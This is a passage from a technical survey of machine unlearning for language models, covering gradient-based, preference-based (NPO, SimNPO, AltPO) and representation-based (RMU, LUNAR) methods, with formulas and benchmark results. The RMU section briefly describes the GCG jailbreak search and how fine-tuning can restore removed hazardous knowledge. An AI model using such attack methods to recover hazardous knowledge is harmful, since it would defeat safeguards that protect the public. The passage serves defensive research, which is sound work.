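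The best evidence that this addresses the cause comes from Cha and colleagues, who replaced the gradient ascent term in gradient difference with the hinge loss and kept the retain loss unchanged. The smallest model's perplexity then ended at 18.1, close to its starting value, instead of 54.2. The largest model's ended at 10.7 instead of 17.9. But benchmark accuracy hardly differed between the two losses, and the smallest model needed 17 passes with the hinge loss instead of five.

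Cha and colleagues found that unlearning with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, did more damage than updating all the weights, even though LoRA trains only about 1% as many parameters. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. With gradient difference, LoRA sometimes failed to remove the passages within 20 passes, and when it succeeded, perplexity in the largest model reached 61.1, compared with 17.9 for updating all the weights.

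They then initialized the adapters from the parts of the weights that mattered most for the forget set relative to the retain set. This sped up forgetting, but with gradient difference it also sped up the divergence, raising perplexity further, to 68.7. With the hinge loss, the same change lowered perplexity from 22.2 to 16.0. Low-rank updates save computation but don't remove the need for a bounded loss, and even the best low-rank version did more harm than training all the weights with the hinge loss.

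### Balancing two gradients

Even with a bounded loss, an update that makes the model forget one author can damage its knowledge of another. In *GRU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked this on TOFU by measuring the angle between the gradients of the forget objective and the retain loss during gradient ascent. The two gradients pointed in increasingly opposed directions, and the loss on retained questions rose.

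A model has billions of weights, but two are enough to show the conflict. Let u be the gradient of the forget objective, which falls as the model forgets, and r the gradient of the retain loss:

$$u = (1,-3), \qquad r = (2,2)$$

An update subtracts η times some combination of these vectors. For a small step, this changes the retain loss by −η times the dot product of r and that combination. If the update uses u alone, the dot product is 2 − 6 = −4, and the retain loss rises by 4η.

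Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU), the method of Wang and colleagues, removes the part of u that conflicts with r:

$$\tilde u = u + \frac{\max(-u\cdot r,\,0)}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

Here −u·r is 4 and the squared length of r is 8, so the correction is half of r, and the new direction is (1, −3) + (1, 1) = (2, −2). This direction is at right angles to r and leaves the retain loss unchanged. The forget objective still falls by 8η, compared with 10η before. If u and r do not conflict, the formula does not change u. If they point in exactly opposite directions, the update becomes zero.

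Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, start from another difficulty, which is that the two gradients can differ greatly in size. Plain gradient difference with λ = 1 follows u + r = (3, −1), which improves both losses. But if u grows tenfold, to (10, −30), the sum is (12, −28) and the retain loss rises by 32η. Their method, normalized gradient difference (NGDiff), scales both gradients to length one before adding them:

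$$g = \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert} + \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

| Method | Change in retain loss when u = (1, −3) | When u = (10, −30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | +4η | +40η |
| Gradient difference | −4η | +32η |
| GRU | 0 | 0 |
| NGDiff | −1.6η | −1.6η |

Bu and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, NGDiff improves both objectives at once up to a negligible error, unless the two gradients are exactly parallel. They also set the learning rate automatically. Every ten steps, the algorithm tries a small move forward and a small move back, fits a parabola to the retain loss at the three points, and picks the learning rate that would take the model to the parabola's lowest point. They report that NGDiff achieved 40% higher model utility than other methods on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, at a similar level of forgetting. Wang and colleagues report that adding GRU to existing methods improved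 retention on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE while keeping unlearning strong.

These guarantees hold only for small steps and only for the text in the retain set. A small batch of retain examples gives a noisy estimate of r, so GRU averages it over recent steps. Projection also leaves the forget loss unbounded. *UNO* (2025) tried to use projected ascent to make an image generator forget the handwritten digit 1, and found that it tended to destroy the other digits too unless the learning rate was very low. Projection and a fading push address different faults, so there is a good case for using both.

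Another group of methods ranks the two goals instead of adding them together. The method called *BLUR*, which has nothing to do with the benchmark of the same name, uses bi-level optimization:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\quad\text{such that}\quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta')$$

One bilevel approach looks for the model that retains the most among all those that forget as well as possible. Plain gradient ascent can't serve as the inner problem because its objective has no minimum, so there is no set of best solutions to search. *OFMU* (2025) also puts forgetting first, and adds a penalty that makes the forget and retain gradients less similar.

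*BLADE* (2026) reverses the order. Forgotten and retained knowledge share activations, so any forgetting step disturbs both. The algorithm therefore first takes several training steps on the retain set to stabilize the model. An outer loop then takes a forgetting step, with a capped forget loss and a limit ε on how far the retain loss may rise. The right order probably depends on the purpose. A developer removing hazardous knowledge may want forgetting to come first, while one handling many small privacy requests may prefer a fixed limit on the damage to retained knowledge.

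### When the balance point is the wrong target

All these methods assume that forgetting means a high loss on the forget set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues dispute this for deletion requests. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on any other unseen data. They prove that the probability of the two accuracies differing by at least ε is at most

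$$2e^{-2|F|\varepsilon^2}$$

where |F| is the number of forgotten examples. For 1,000 examples and a difference of five percentage points, this is about 1.3%. A method that drives accuracy on those examples toward zero is therefore moving away from the retrained model.

They tested gradient ascent on image classifiers, with and without training on retained data. Most runs either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. In one of the few successes, removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as retraining. They also constructed a logistic regression problem in which gradient difference moves the model away from the retrained solution from the first step, so leaving the model unchanged would have been better.

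Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, calculate the size of the error exactly for linear regression. Write ρ for the weight on the ascent term and n for the number of training examples. With a single example to forget, the unlearned and retrained models' predictions for it differ by

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,e, \qquad s = \frac{\rho k}{n}$$

Here e is the retrained model's own error on the example, and k measures how distinctive the example is compared with the retained data. The method overshoots by about a tenth of that error at s = 0.1, by the whole error at s = 0.5, and by nine times the error at s = 0.9. At s = 1 the objective no longer has a minimum. Tuning ρ can shrink the overshoot, but gradient difference reaches the retrained model only when ρ = 0, which is training on the retain set alone, or when the retrained model predicts the forgotten example perfectly.

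This objection is serious for privacy, where an unusually low probability can itself reveal a deletion. It is weaker for hazardous knowledge, because the forget set is far from a random sample and the developer is not trying to match a retrained model. The proofs also concern much simpler models, so they show how gradient methods can go wrong but not how often this happens in language models.

### Does a tuned gradient method still compete?

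*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* compares objectives by taking the dot product, at each training step, of the unlearning objective's gradient and the gradient of the model's loss on a set of text. This shows whether the step improves or harms the model's performance on that text. Plain gradient ascent harmed performance on retained text about as much as on the forget set, where harm was intended. Weighting reduced the harm to retained text much more than it weakened the forgetting. Without a retain loss, every objective tested still did some harm to retained text, so weighting doesn't make that loss unnecessary.

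Weighted gradient ascent then did well on TOFU, where one score measured how much the model retained of the answers it was meant to forget, and the same score was computed for the answers it was meant to keep. With the KL penalty and 20 authors to forget, weighted ascent lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.03 on the answers to forget and from 0.83 to 0.66 on the answers to keep. Plain ascent reduced both to zero. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a leading newer method at the time, left 0.14 on the answers to forget but only 0.13 on the answers to keep. The paper recommends weighted ascent as the default partly because it has only one extra setting to tune.

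The comparison used Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. The models learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning, so these are probably easier to remove than older knowledge. The result also depends on the metric. By forget quality, NPO came closer than weighted ascent to the retrained Llama model in the 20-author test, although both were far from passing.

Later papers often compare their methods with weaker baselines. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes gradient difference and KL penalties as widely used baselines. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), which proposes a different fix for ascent, tests it against plain ascent, gradient difference, a KL penalty and NPO, among others, but not against the weighted version of ascent. A new method that beats only plain ascent may do better because its updates weaken as forgetting proceeds, an effect that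 one extra factor in the ascent loss would also have provided. NPO's gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the forget text becomes less likely than it was under the original model.

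## Preference-based forgetting

NPO's fading weight comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred by a person and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues treat the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer with no preferred answer. On this view, a model has forgotten a passage once it assigns the passage a much lower probability than the original model did, and training should then have little further effect on it.

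### From pairs of answers to rejected answers alone

Developers used to do preference training in two stages. They trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people like, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, replaced both stages with a single loss.

Suppose each answer y to a prompt x has a reward s(x, y), and the developer wants high rewards without straying far from the original model. The best possible model then has a known form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

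$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to the original, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(p*/p_original) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO assumes that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(s_w − s_l), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The two answers share a prompt, so the prompt term cancels. The loss is

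$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log r_w-\beta\log r_l)\big]$$

where r is the ratio of an answer's current probability to its original probability. NPO deletes the term for the preferred answer:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^\beta)\big]$$

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* calls this step heuristic, and with only one answer the prompt term indeed has nothing to cancel against. The loss amounts to comparing the forget text with an imaginary answer whose probability never changes. Unlike the ascent loss, it can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by

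$$W=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

At the start r = 1, so the weight is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. If an answer about Hina Ameen has 25 tokens, and training has cut the probability of each to about 14% of its original value, the log ratio for the whole answer is −50. With β = 0.1, r^β is e^(−5), or 0.0067, and the weight is about 0.013.

| Log ratio of the answer | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
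|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| −20 | 0.90 | 0.24 | almost 0 |
| −50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | almost 0 |

A small β makes the loss behave like gradient ascent. When β log r is close to zero, log(1 + r^β) is approximately log 2 + (β log r)/2. Multiplying by 2/β gives a constant plus log r, which has the same gradient as the ascent loss.

### Slower divergence, in theory and on TOFU

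Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO diverges much more slowly than ascent in logistic regression, a simple model that assigns each example one of two labels. Their theorem assumes that the n forget examples are linearly independent and nearly at right angles to one another. It also assumes fixed limits on the lengths of the examples and on the starting weights, and for NPO a learning rate η of at most 1. The distance D measures how far the model's outputs on the forget examples have moved after t steps. Up to constants that depend on these limits and, for NPO, on β,

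$$D_{\text{ascent}}\approx\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n},\qquad D_{\text{NPO}}\approx\sqrt n\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\eta t}{n}\Big)$$

Gradient ascent moves the logit by roughly the same amount c at each step, for a total of about ct after t steps. Negative preference optimization (NPO) shrinks each step by a factor of about e^(−βb), where b is the distance the logit has already moved, so the total is about log(1 + βct)/β. With β = 0.1 and c = 1, a thousand steps move the logit by 1,000 under gradient ascent and by 46 under NPO, and ten thousand steps move it by 10,000 and 69.

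NPO still never converges. The theorem's orthogonality assumption also fits TOFU poorly, because the dataset has 20 questions about each author. The theorem doesn't cover damage to retained knowledge either.

The TOFU experiments with Llama-2-7B are more direct evidence. When Zhang and colleagues removed ten authors, only NPO and its variants exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. With twenty authors, only NPO plus a retain loss did so while preserving most of the model's utility. They compared the methods at the epoch where each reached its best forget quality. This helps gradient ascent more than NPO, because ascent's forget quality soon fell again while NPO's levelled off.

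Raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but at a weight of 5, forget quality fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as a retrained model would. The best weight depended on the size of the forget set. When they removed half of the authors, forget quality was only about 0.001 at the default weight but passed 0.05 at a weight of 5. At a weight of 12, they could remove 90% of the authors. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both of these runs.

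### SimNPO and the choice of yardstick

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that the original model is a poor reference point for measuring forgetting. Three of the four people who devised NPO worked on the paper. NPO weights an answer by how far its probability has fallen from its original value, not by how likely it is now. If two answers both have a log probability of −45, but one started at −5 and the other at −25, their weights with β = 0.1 are 0.04 and 0.24. NPO therefore pushes down less on the answer that was more likely under the original model.

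Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the retain set and only half of a ten-author forget set, then used NPO to unlearn both halves. Forget quality was 0.47 on the half that the model had not been trained on, but 0.00 on the half it had memorized. Answer length also matters, because NPO adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens, so long answers produce larger gradients than short ones at the same weight. In the ordinary ten-author test, forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. Fan and colleagues also found that most weights stay near 1 throughout the first pass over the data, when NPO does much of its damage to utility.

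Their method, SimNPO, removes the original model from the loss and averages over the |y| tokens of the answer:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

The margin γ is normally zero, because larger values reduce utility. Write q for the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The weight on the ascent gradient is then

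$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^\beta}{1+q^\beta}$$

With β = 2.5, the second factor is 0.87 at q = 0.9, 0.30 at q = 0.5 and 0.006 at q = 0.1. SimNPO thus resembles weighted gradient ascent, whose weights also depend only on current probabilities, but SimNPO computes one weight for the whole answer instead of one for each token.

| Test and measure | NPO | SimNPO | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
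| TOFU, 10 authors: forget quality | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| TOFU, 10 authors: model utility | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| TOFU, 20 authors: forget quality | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| TOFU, 20 authors: model utility | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| MUSE news: knowledge of forgotten articles | 56.9 | 44.8 | 33.3 |
| MUSE news: knowledge of retained articles | 37.6 | 39.7 | 53.8 |
| MUSE books: retained knowledge | 23.7 | 48.3 | 74.5 |

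In the experiment with the half-memorized forget set, SimNPO reached 0.70 on both halves. This result is better evidence for the diagnosis than the overall scores, because the experiment varies the one thing the criticism is about. SimNPO also improved the generated text. Hina Ameen's parents are a real estate agent and a doctor. When asked for their professions, the NPO model answered with a research scientist and a counselor but then inserted the German word "Unterscheidung", while the SimNPO model gave the same wrong professions without it.

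### AltPO and the missing preferred answer

NPO trains the model against the answers in the forget set but provides no replacement. DPO can supply one, most simply "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also began to say they didn't know the answers to commonsense questions. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) introduces AltPO, which uses plausible false answers instead. AltPO prompts the original model to rewrite each answer in the forget set with different facts. It then applies the DPO loss, with the invented answer preferred and the true answer rejected, and adds an ordinary retain loss.

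The AltPO paper also measures whether answers about forgotten authors still make sense, which TOFU's standard scores don't cover. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was sensible and consistent with the question. With 20 authors to forget, NPO and AltPO had similar forget quality (0.68 and 0.74), but only 20% of NPO's answers passed, compared with 86% of AltPO's. The paper's ablation table gives 52% for NPO, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but AltPO is well ahead in both tables.

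Both halves of the loss are necessary. When Mekala and colleagues trained on the invented answers without lowering the probability of the true ones, forget quality was almost zero. Forget quality also rose with the number of invented answers per question, from 0.06 with one to 0.10 with two and 0.74 with five, but it was only 0.25 with ten. A model trained on one invented answer tends to repeat it confidently, which adds misinformation, while training on several leaves the model less certain.

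The model that generates the invented answers could leak the correct ones if it has already learned them. Mekala and colleagues therefore generated the answers with a version of Llama 2 that had never been trained on TOFU, and forget quality was about the same, at 0.71. AltPO needs questions with answers, so developers would have to adapt it to use it on novels or research papers.

### When the wording goes but the fact stays

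Lowering the probability of one answer can raise the probability of a paraphrase. Suppose a model gives the exact answer a probability of 0.7, a paraphrase 0.2 and everything else 0.1. If training cuts the exact answer to 0.07 and the others grow in proportion, the paraphrase rises to 0.62. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the squeezing effect in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. They used NPO to make a model forget which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The probability of the original sentence fell to 0.06, but the model still replied correctly, "She mainly writes in English."

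This example is weaker than it looks, since a retrained model might well guess English too. But other results also suggest that forgetting depends on wording. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that gradient ascent and NPO both do well on ordinary questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences but generalize poorly to a less familiar format. They seemed to generalize better on Mistral, but those models had lost almost as much of the knowledge they were supposed to keep as of the knowledge they were supposed to forget.

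*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* proposes unlearning the alternatives the model is most likely to produce, along with the original answer. One version of its method lowers the probability of the model's currently most likely tokens. The other samples complete answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. Both beat earlier methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Both also update what is forgotten as the model changes, which directly addresses the squeezing effect. However, the sampled answers could include harmless text that the model should keep.

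Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, trace weak forgetting to the fixed original model instead. Where that model was already confident, they argue, the ratio is small and so is the penalty. They compare each token's probability p with 1 − p, which gives the weight

$$\beta\,\frac{p^\beta}{p^\beta+(1-p)^\beta}$$

At β = 1, this equals p, and CALIBURN is the same as weighted gradient ascent with α = 1, apart from averaging over the length of the answer. Preference-based and gradient-based work has thus produced nearly the same update. In a Harry Potter example, CALIBURN mainly lowered the probability of words such as "magical", while NPO spread the reduction over the whole answer.

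### Tuning β

The best β differs widely between tasks. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used 0.05 for NPO on MUSE and 0.4 on TOFU. SimNPO also needed different values, and the same paper used 1 for the MUSE novels and 0.05 for the news articles. When *BLUR*, the bi-level method, used NPO as its forget loss on the news articles, large values of β failed to remove the target, and 0.05 worked only with the higher of two learning rates.

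Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. On the 20-author TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, Fan and colleagues measured a forget quality of 0.29 and a utility of 0.55 for NPO, after tuning it with β only between 0.05 and 0.2. Mekala and colleagues searched over settings themselves and got 0.68 and 0.64 from NPO, which is better than Fan and colleagues' result for SimNPO. Some of SimNPO's reported advantage may therefore come from the settings.

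*Forget What Comes Next* deals with this by running every method over a range of settings and comparing the best trade-offs each can reach. This makes comparisons between papers fairer, but it doesn't show developers which β to use on a new forget set.

### Damage to neighboring knowledge

NPO harms the facts closest to the target more than TOFU's averages show. When Fan and colleagues used it to make a model forget ten invented authors, recall of real authors barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.91, but recall of the other invented authors fell from 0.98 to 0.47. SimNPO did only slightly better, at 0.54. With 20 authors to forget, the average answer probability on the remaining invented authors was 0.76 for SimNPO and 0.46 for NPO.

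*GONE* (2026) measured selectivity on Llama-3-8B as how often a randomly chosen retained answer is more probable than a randomly chosen forgotten one. Guessing would give 50%. NPO scored between 55% and 68%, depending on the kind of question, and a version of DPO scored between 60% and 63%. Gradient ascent scored 11% on direct questions, so it had usually made the retained answers less likely than the forgotten ones. NPO clearly improves on gradient ascent, but it separates retained from forgotten knowledge only weakly.

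The usual remedy is a stronger retain loss, which Zhang and colleagues' results show can also help with forgetting. It has not been enough to protect general ability when models unlearn hazardous knowledge. Fan and colleagues reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 26%, close to guessing, with both NPO and SimNPO, but general accuracy on MMLU fell from 59% to 44% with NPO and to 48% with SimNPO. RMU, which disrupts activations, reduced biology accuracy only to 32% but kept MMLU accuracy at 57%. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to RMU updating only three layers, while their versions of NPO and SimNPO update the whole model.

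## Disrupting internal representations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model so that its activations become useless whenever it processes text on a dangerous subject. Later layers then receive little usable information, however a user phrases the question. RMU doesn't require a list of forbidden answers. Li and colleagues designed it for hazardous knowledge, where a developer can collect papers on a subject but can't anticipate every question about it.

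Some evidence favors intervening on internal representations rather than at the output. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried several losses that act on the final logits. The best one strongly suppressed the model's ability to recall a hazardous answer, but the model could still recognize the answer in a multiple-choice question. Losses that act on intermediate activations removed both abilities.

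### How RMU works

The developer picks a layer and draws a random vector u, with every entry between 0 and 1, which is then rescaled to length one and never changes during training. A number c sets how far out along u the target lies. For each token t in the forget set, training pushes the activation h(t) at the chosen layer toward cu. For each token in the retain set, it holds the activation close to its value in the original model:

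$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\text{original}}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here |x| is the number of tokens in a text and α is the weight on the retain loss. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used layer 7, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and u = (0.6, 0.8). The target is then (3.9, 5.2). If a token in a virology paper has the activation (1, 2), its forget loss is 2.9² + 3.2², or 18.65. Training moves the activation to (3.5, 4.8), and the loss drops to 0.32. If the same update shifts a harmless token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the squared distance is only 0.01, but multiplying it by α gives 12. A shift of 0.125 would add 18.75, more than offsetting the drop in forget loss.

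Li and colleagues update only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the chosen layer and the two before it. An MLP processes each token separately, and they believe models encode knowledge there. Limiting updates this way saves memory, which made it practical to unlearn on larger models. To remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, they alternate updates between the two subjects.

An earlier version of the method, called CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues later found that the direction hardly mattered. CUT worked because it made the activations longer, and a random vector of the same length worked equally well. In the example above, the activation's length grows from 2.2 to 5.9. The direction may still affect what the model does instead of answering, since *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that the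 choice of target vector can produce controllable side behaviors.

### The first results on hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity from three open models. They left chemistry alone because they were less sure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of ability. The table gives scores before and after unlearning, as percentages except for MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades the model's conversation.

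| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
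| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The three older methods tested on Zephyr did much worse than RMU. SCRUB, which removed the most biology knowledge of the three, left biology accuracy at 43.8% and lowered MMLU accuracy to 51.2% and the MT-Bench score to 1.43. When Pal and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr, they got nearly the same biology score as the original experiment.

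The chemistry scores suggest that RMU did not simply make the models worse at technical questions. But most of the damage to neighboring subjects does not show in the overall MMLU score. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counts equally, Zephyr's 26-point drop in virology lowers the average by less than half a point. After unlearning, Zephyr and Yi do no better than chance on the virology questions.

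In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) tested a possible remedy with a variant of RMU. They used a retain set of related biology and computing texts, which Li and colleagues had set aside in favor of Wikipedia. This nearly stopped the unlearning at layer 7, where Zephyr's biology accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 62.6%. At layer 6, biology accuracy fell to 28.1%, but MMLU accuracy collapsed to 30.1%. Dang, Pham and colleagues attribute these results to overlap between the retain and forget texts. On average, about 21% of the words in a retained biology paper also appeared in a given forget document, and for cybersecurity the figure was 27.5%.

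### Why the scale depends on the layer

The right value of c varies a great deal. Li and colleagues set it to 6.5 for Zephyr but to 300 for Yi and Mixtral. When Dang and colleagues kept it at 6.5 on Zephyr and varied the target layer from the 3rd to the 31st, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 but failed in the later ones.

They attribute the failure to activations getting longer as text passes through the network. In the early layers, activations on the forget set started out shorter than c and grew toward it during training. From layer 11 on, they were already longer than c and barely changed. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because the squared loss should also pull activations longer than c toward the shorter target. The explanation does fit the earlier finding that RMU works by lengthening activations.

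Adaptive RMU sets the target's length separately for each text, as a multiple β of the activation's length in the original model:

$$\text{target}=\beta\,\lVert h_{\text{original}}(x)\rVert\,u$$

With β = 5, an activation of length 2 gets a target of length 10, and one of length 20 gets a target of length 100. A fixed c of 6.5 would lengthen the first activation and shorten the second. The developer still has to find β by trial and error, but no longer needs a new c for every layer.

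At layer 7 on Zephyr, Adaptive RMU reduced biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% in Dang and colleagues' own run of RMU. MMLU accuracy was also lower, at 55.0% compared with 56.8%. Raising c in ordinary RMU lowers both scores too, so some of the improvement in unlearning may come from a larger coefficient. Adaptive RMU's advantage is clearer at layers 11 to 31, where biology accuracy was on average 15.6% lower than with RMU.

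The adaptive rule doesn't make every layer a suitable target. On Yi-6B, biology accuracy fell from 64.8% to about 26% when the target was layer 7 or 9, but only to 63.3% at layer 8. On Llama-3-8B, it fell from 71.2% to 28.2% at layer 5, but only to 65.1% at layer 10. Activation length therefore only partly determines whether a layer is suitable, and developers still have to search for one that is.

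Broader subjects are also harder to remove without damaging other knowledge. Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU to make Zephyr forget economics, with textbooks as the forget set. At layer 7, accuracy on economics fell from 58.0% to 27.0%, but accuracy on MMLU's remaining subjects also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%. They had kept the settings from the WMDP experiments, which may have been too aggressive here. When Li and colleagues removed physics with ordinary RMU, scores on mathematics and on MMLU overall changed only slightly.

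### Nonsense answers and the words that trigger them

RMU does not train the model to give a particular response in place of the lost knowledge. Dang and colleagues argue that if every forget token has nearly the same random activation, the logits computed from it are partly random too, and the model becomes less confident in any particular next word. Their derivation treats the later layers as roughly linear around cu, which is a strong simplification. They checked the prediction on 3,260 WMDP questions by recording the highest logit at each of the 30 tokens the model generated. These values were lower after RMU.

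The same randomness hinders one kind of jailbreak. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of odd tokens that makes the model answer a dangerous question when added to it. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which replacement token would help most. When Li and colleagues tried GCG on two questions, it jailbroke the original Yi-34B within 50 steps. The RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computation. Asked about making influenza more virulent, it mostly repeated the letter "A" and the word "more".

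According to Dang and colleagues, changing a word in the prompt hardly changes an activation that RMU has fixed near cu, so the gradients that guide the search are close to zero. An attack that fails for this reason doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers. When they fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, its accuracy recovered. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* likewise attributes most of the effect to "junk" that RMU adds to the model's activations. Later researchers have combined RMU with latent adversarial training to make the unlearning harder to undo.

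RMU can disrupt answers to harmless questions as well as to questions about weapons, where incoherence is tolerable and perhaps even welcome. In Thaker and colleagues' test, including "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option was enough to disrupt answers to harmless questions. This is unsurprising given RMU's loss, which pushes every token of a forget document toward the same point, whether the sentence describes a dangerous procedure or the history of a vaccine. The model can satisfy this objective by detecting the subject's vocabulary, regardless of what the user is asking.

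*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares forget-set terms to the triggers in a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a certain word appears. On this view, the model learns during unlearning to link these terms with disrupted activations, so a single one in a harmless prompt can set off the disruption. The paper proposes random noise augmentation, which adds small random perturbations to the internal representations of retained text during unlearning. This trains the model to work properly even when its activations are slightly off, as they are when a forgotten term appears in an ordinary question.

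This kind of noise should help most when the term causes only a small shift. If the term moves the activation most of the way to cu, the activation is far outside the range covered by the noise. The noise also doesn't narrow the forgotten subject, so an introductory virology question would still trigger the same disruption.

### Redirecting the model to what it can't answer

Instead of a random target, a developer can use activations that already lead to a sensible reply. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, start from the fact that chat models decline some questions without further training. They collect reference prompts of this kind, either harmful requests or 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. LUNAR then averages the activations for the reference prompts and for the forget set, and takes the difference:

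$$r=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}[a(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}[a(x)]$$

Here a(x) is the output of the MLP in one layer. *TULIP* (2026) writes the loss with a coefficient c that sets the strength of the redirection:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\lVert a_\theta(x)-a_{\text{original}}(x)-c\,r\rVert+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\lVert a_\theta(x)-a_{\text{original}}(x)\rVert$$

If the forget activations average (1, 2) and the reference activations average (4, −1), then r = (3, −3). With c = 1, a forget prompt at (1.2, 1.8) moves to (4.2, −1.2), and one at (0.8, 2.2) moves to (3.8, −0.8). RMU would send both to the same point, while LUNAR preserves the difference between them. Preserving it probably helps the model refer to the question when it declines to answer.

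Shen and colleagues show this with an invented contract between two companies, taken from the PISTOL benchmark. When asked for the contract's effective date, the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date and named both companies. The models unlearned with gradient ascent and with NPO each gave a wrong date. The model unlearned with plain DPO replied, "I'm not sure what you're asking."

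LUNAR trains only the last weight matrix of the MLP, usually in a single layer. With 32 layers and adapters of the same rank, it trains one sixty-fourth as many parameters as the LoRA baseline. Because this matrix is a linear map, an exact formula gives the best weights, although gradient descent takes less computation in practice. Shen and colleagues choose the layer that yields replies most like sentences that admit to lacking the information and least like sentences that refuse for irrelevant reasons, such as danger. Without the second comparison, a model steered toward harmful requests might say that a contract is too unsafe to discuss.

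The main result is an improvement of between 2.9 and 11.7 times on PISTOL, depending on the model, in a measure called the deviation score:

$$100\sqrt{F^2+(1-R)^2}$$

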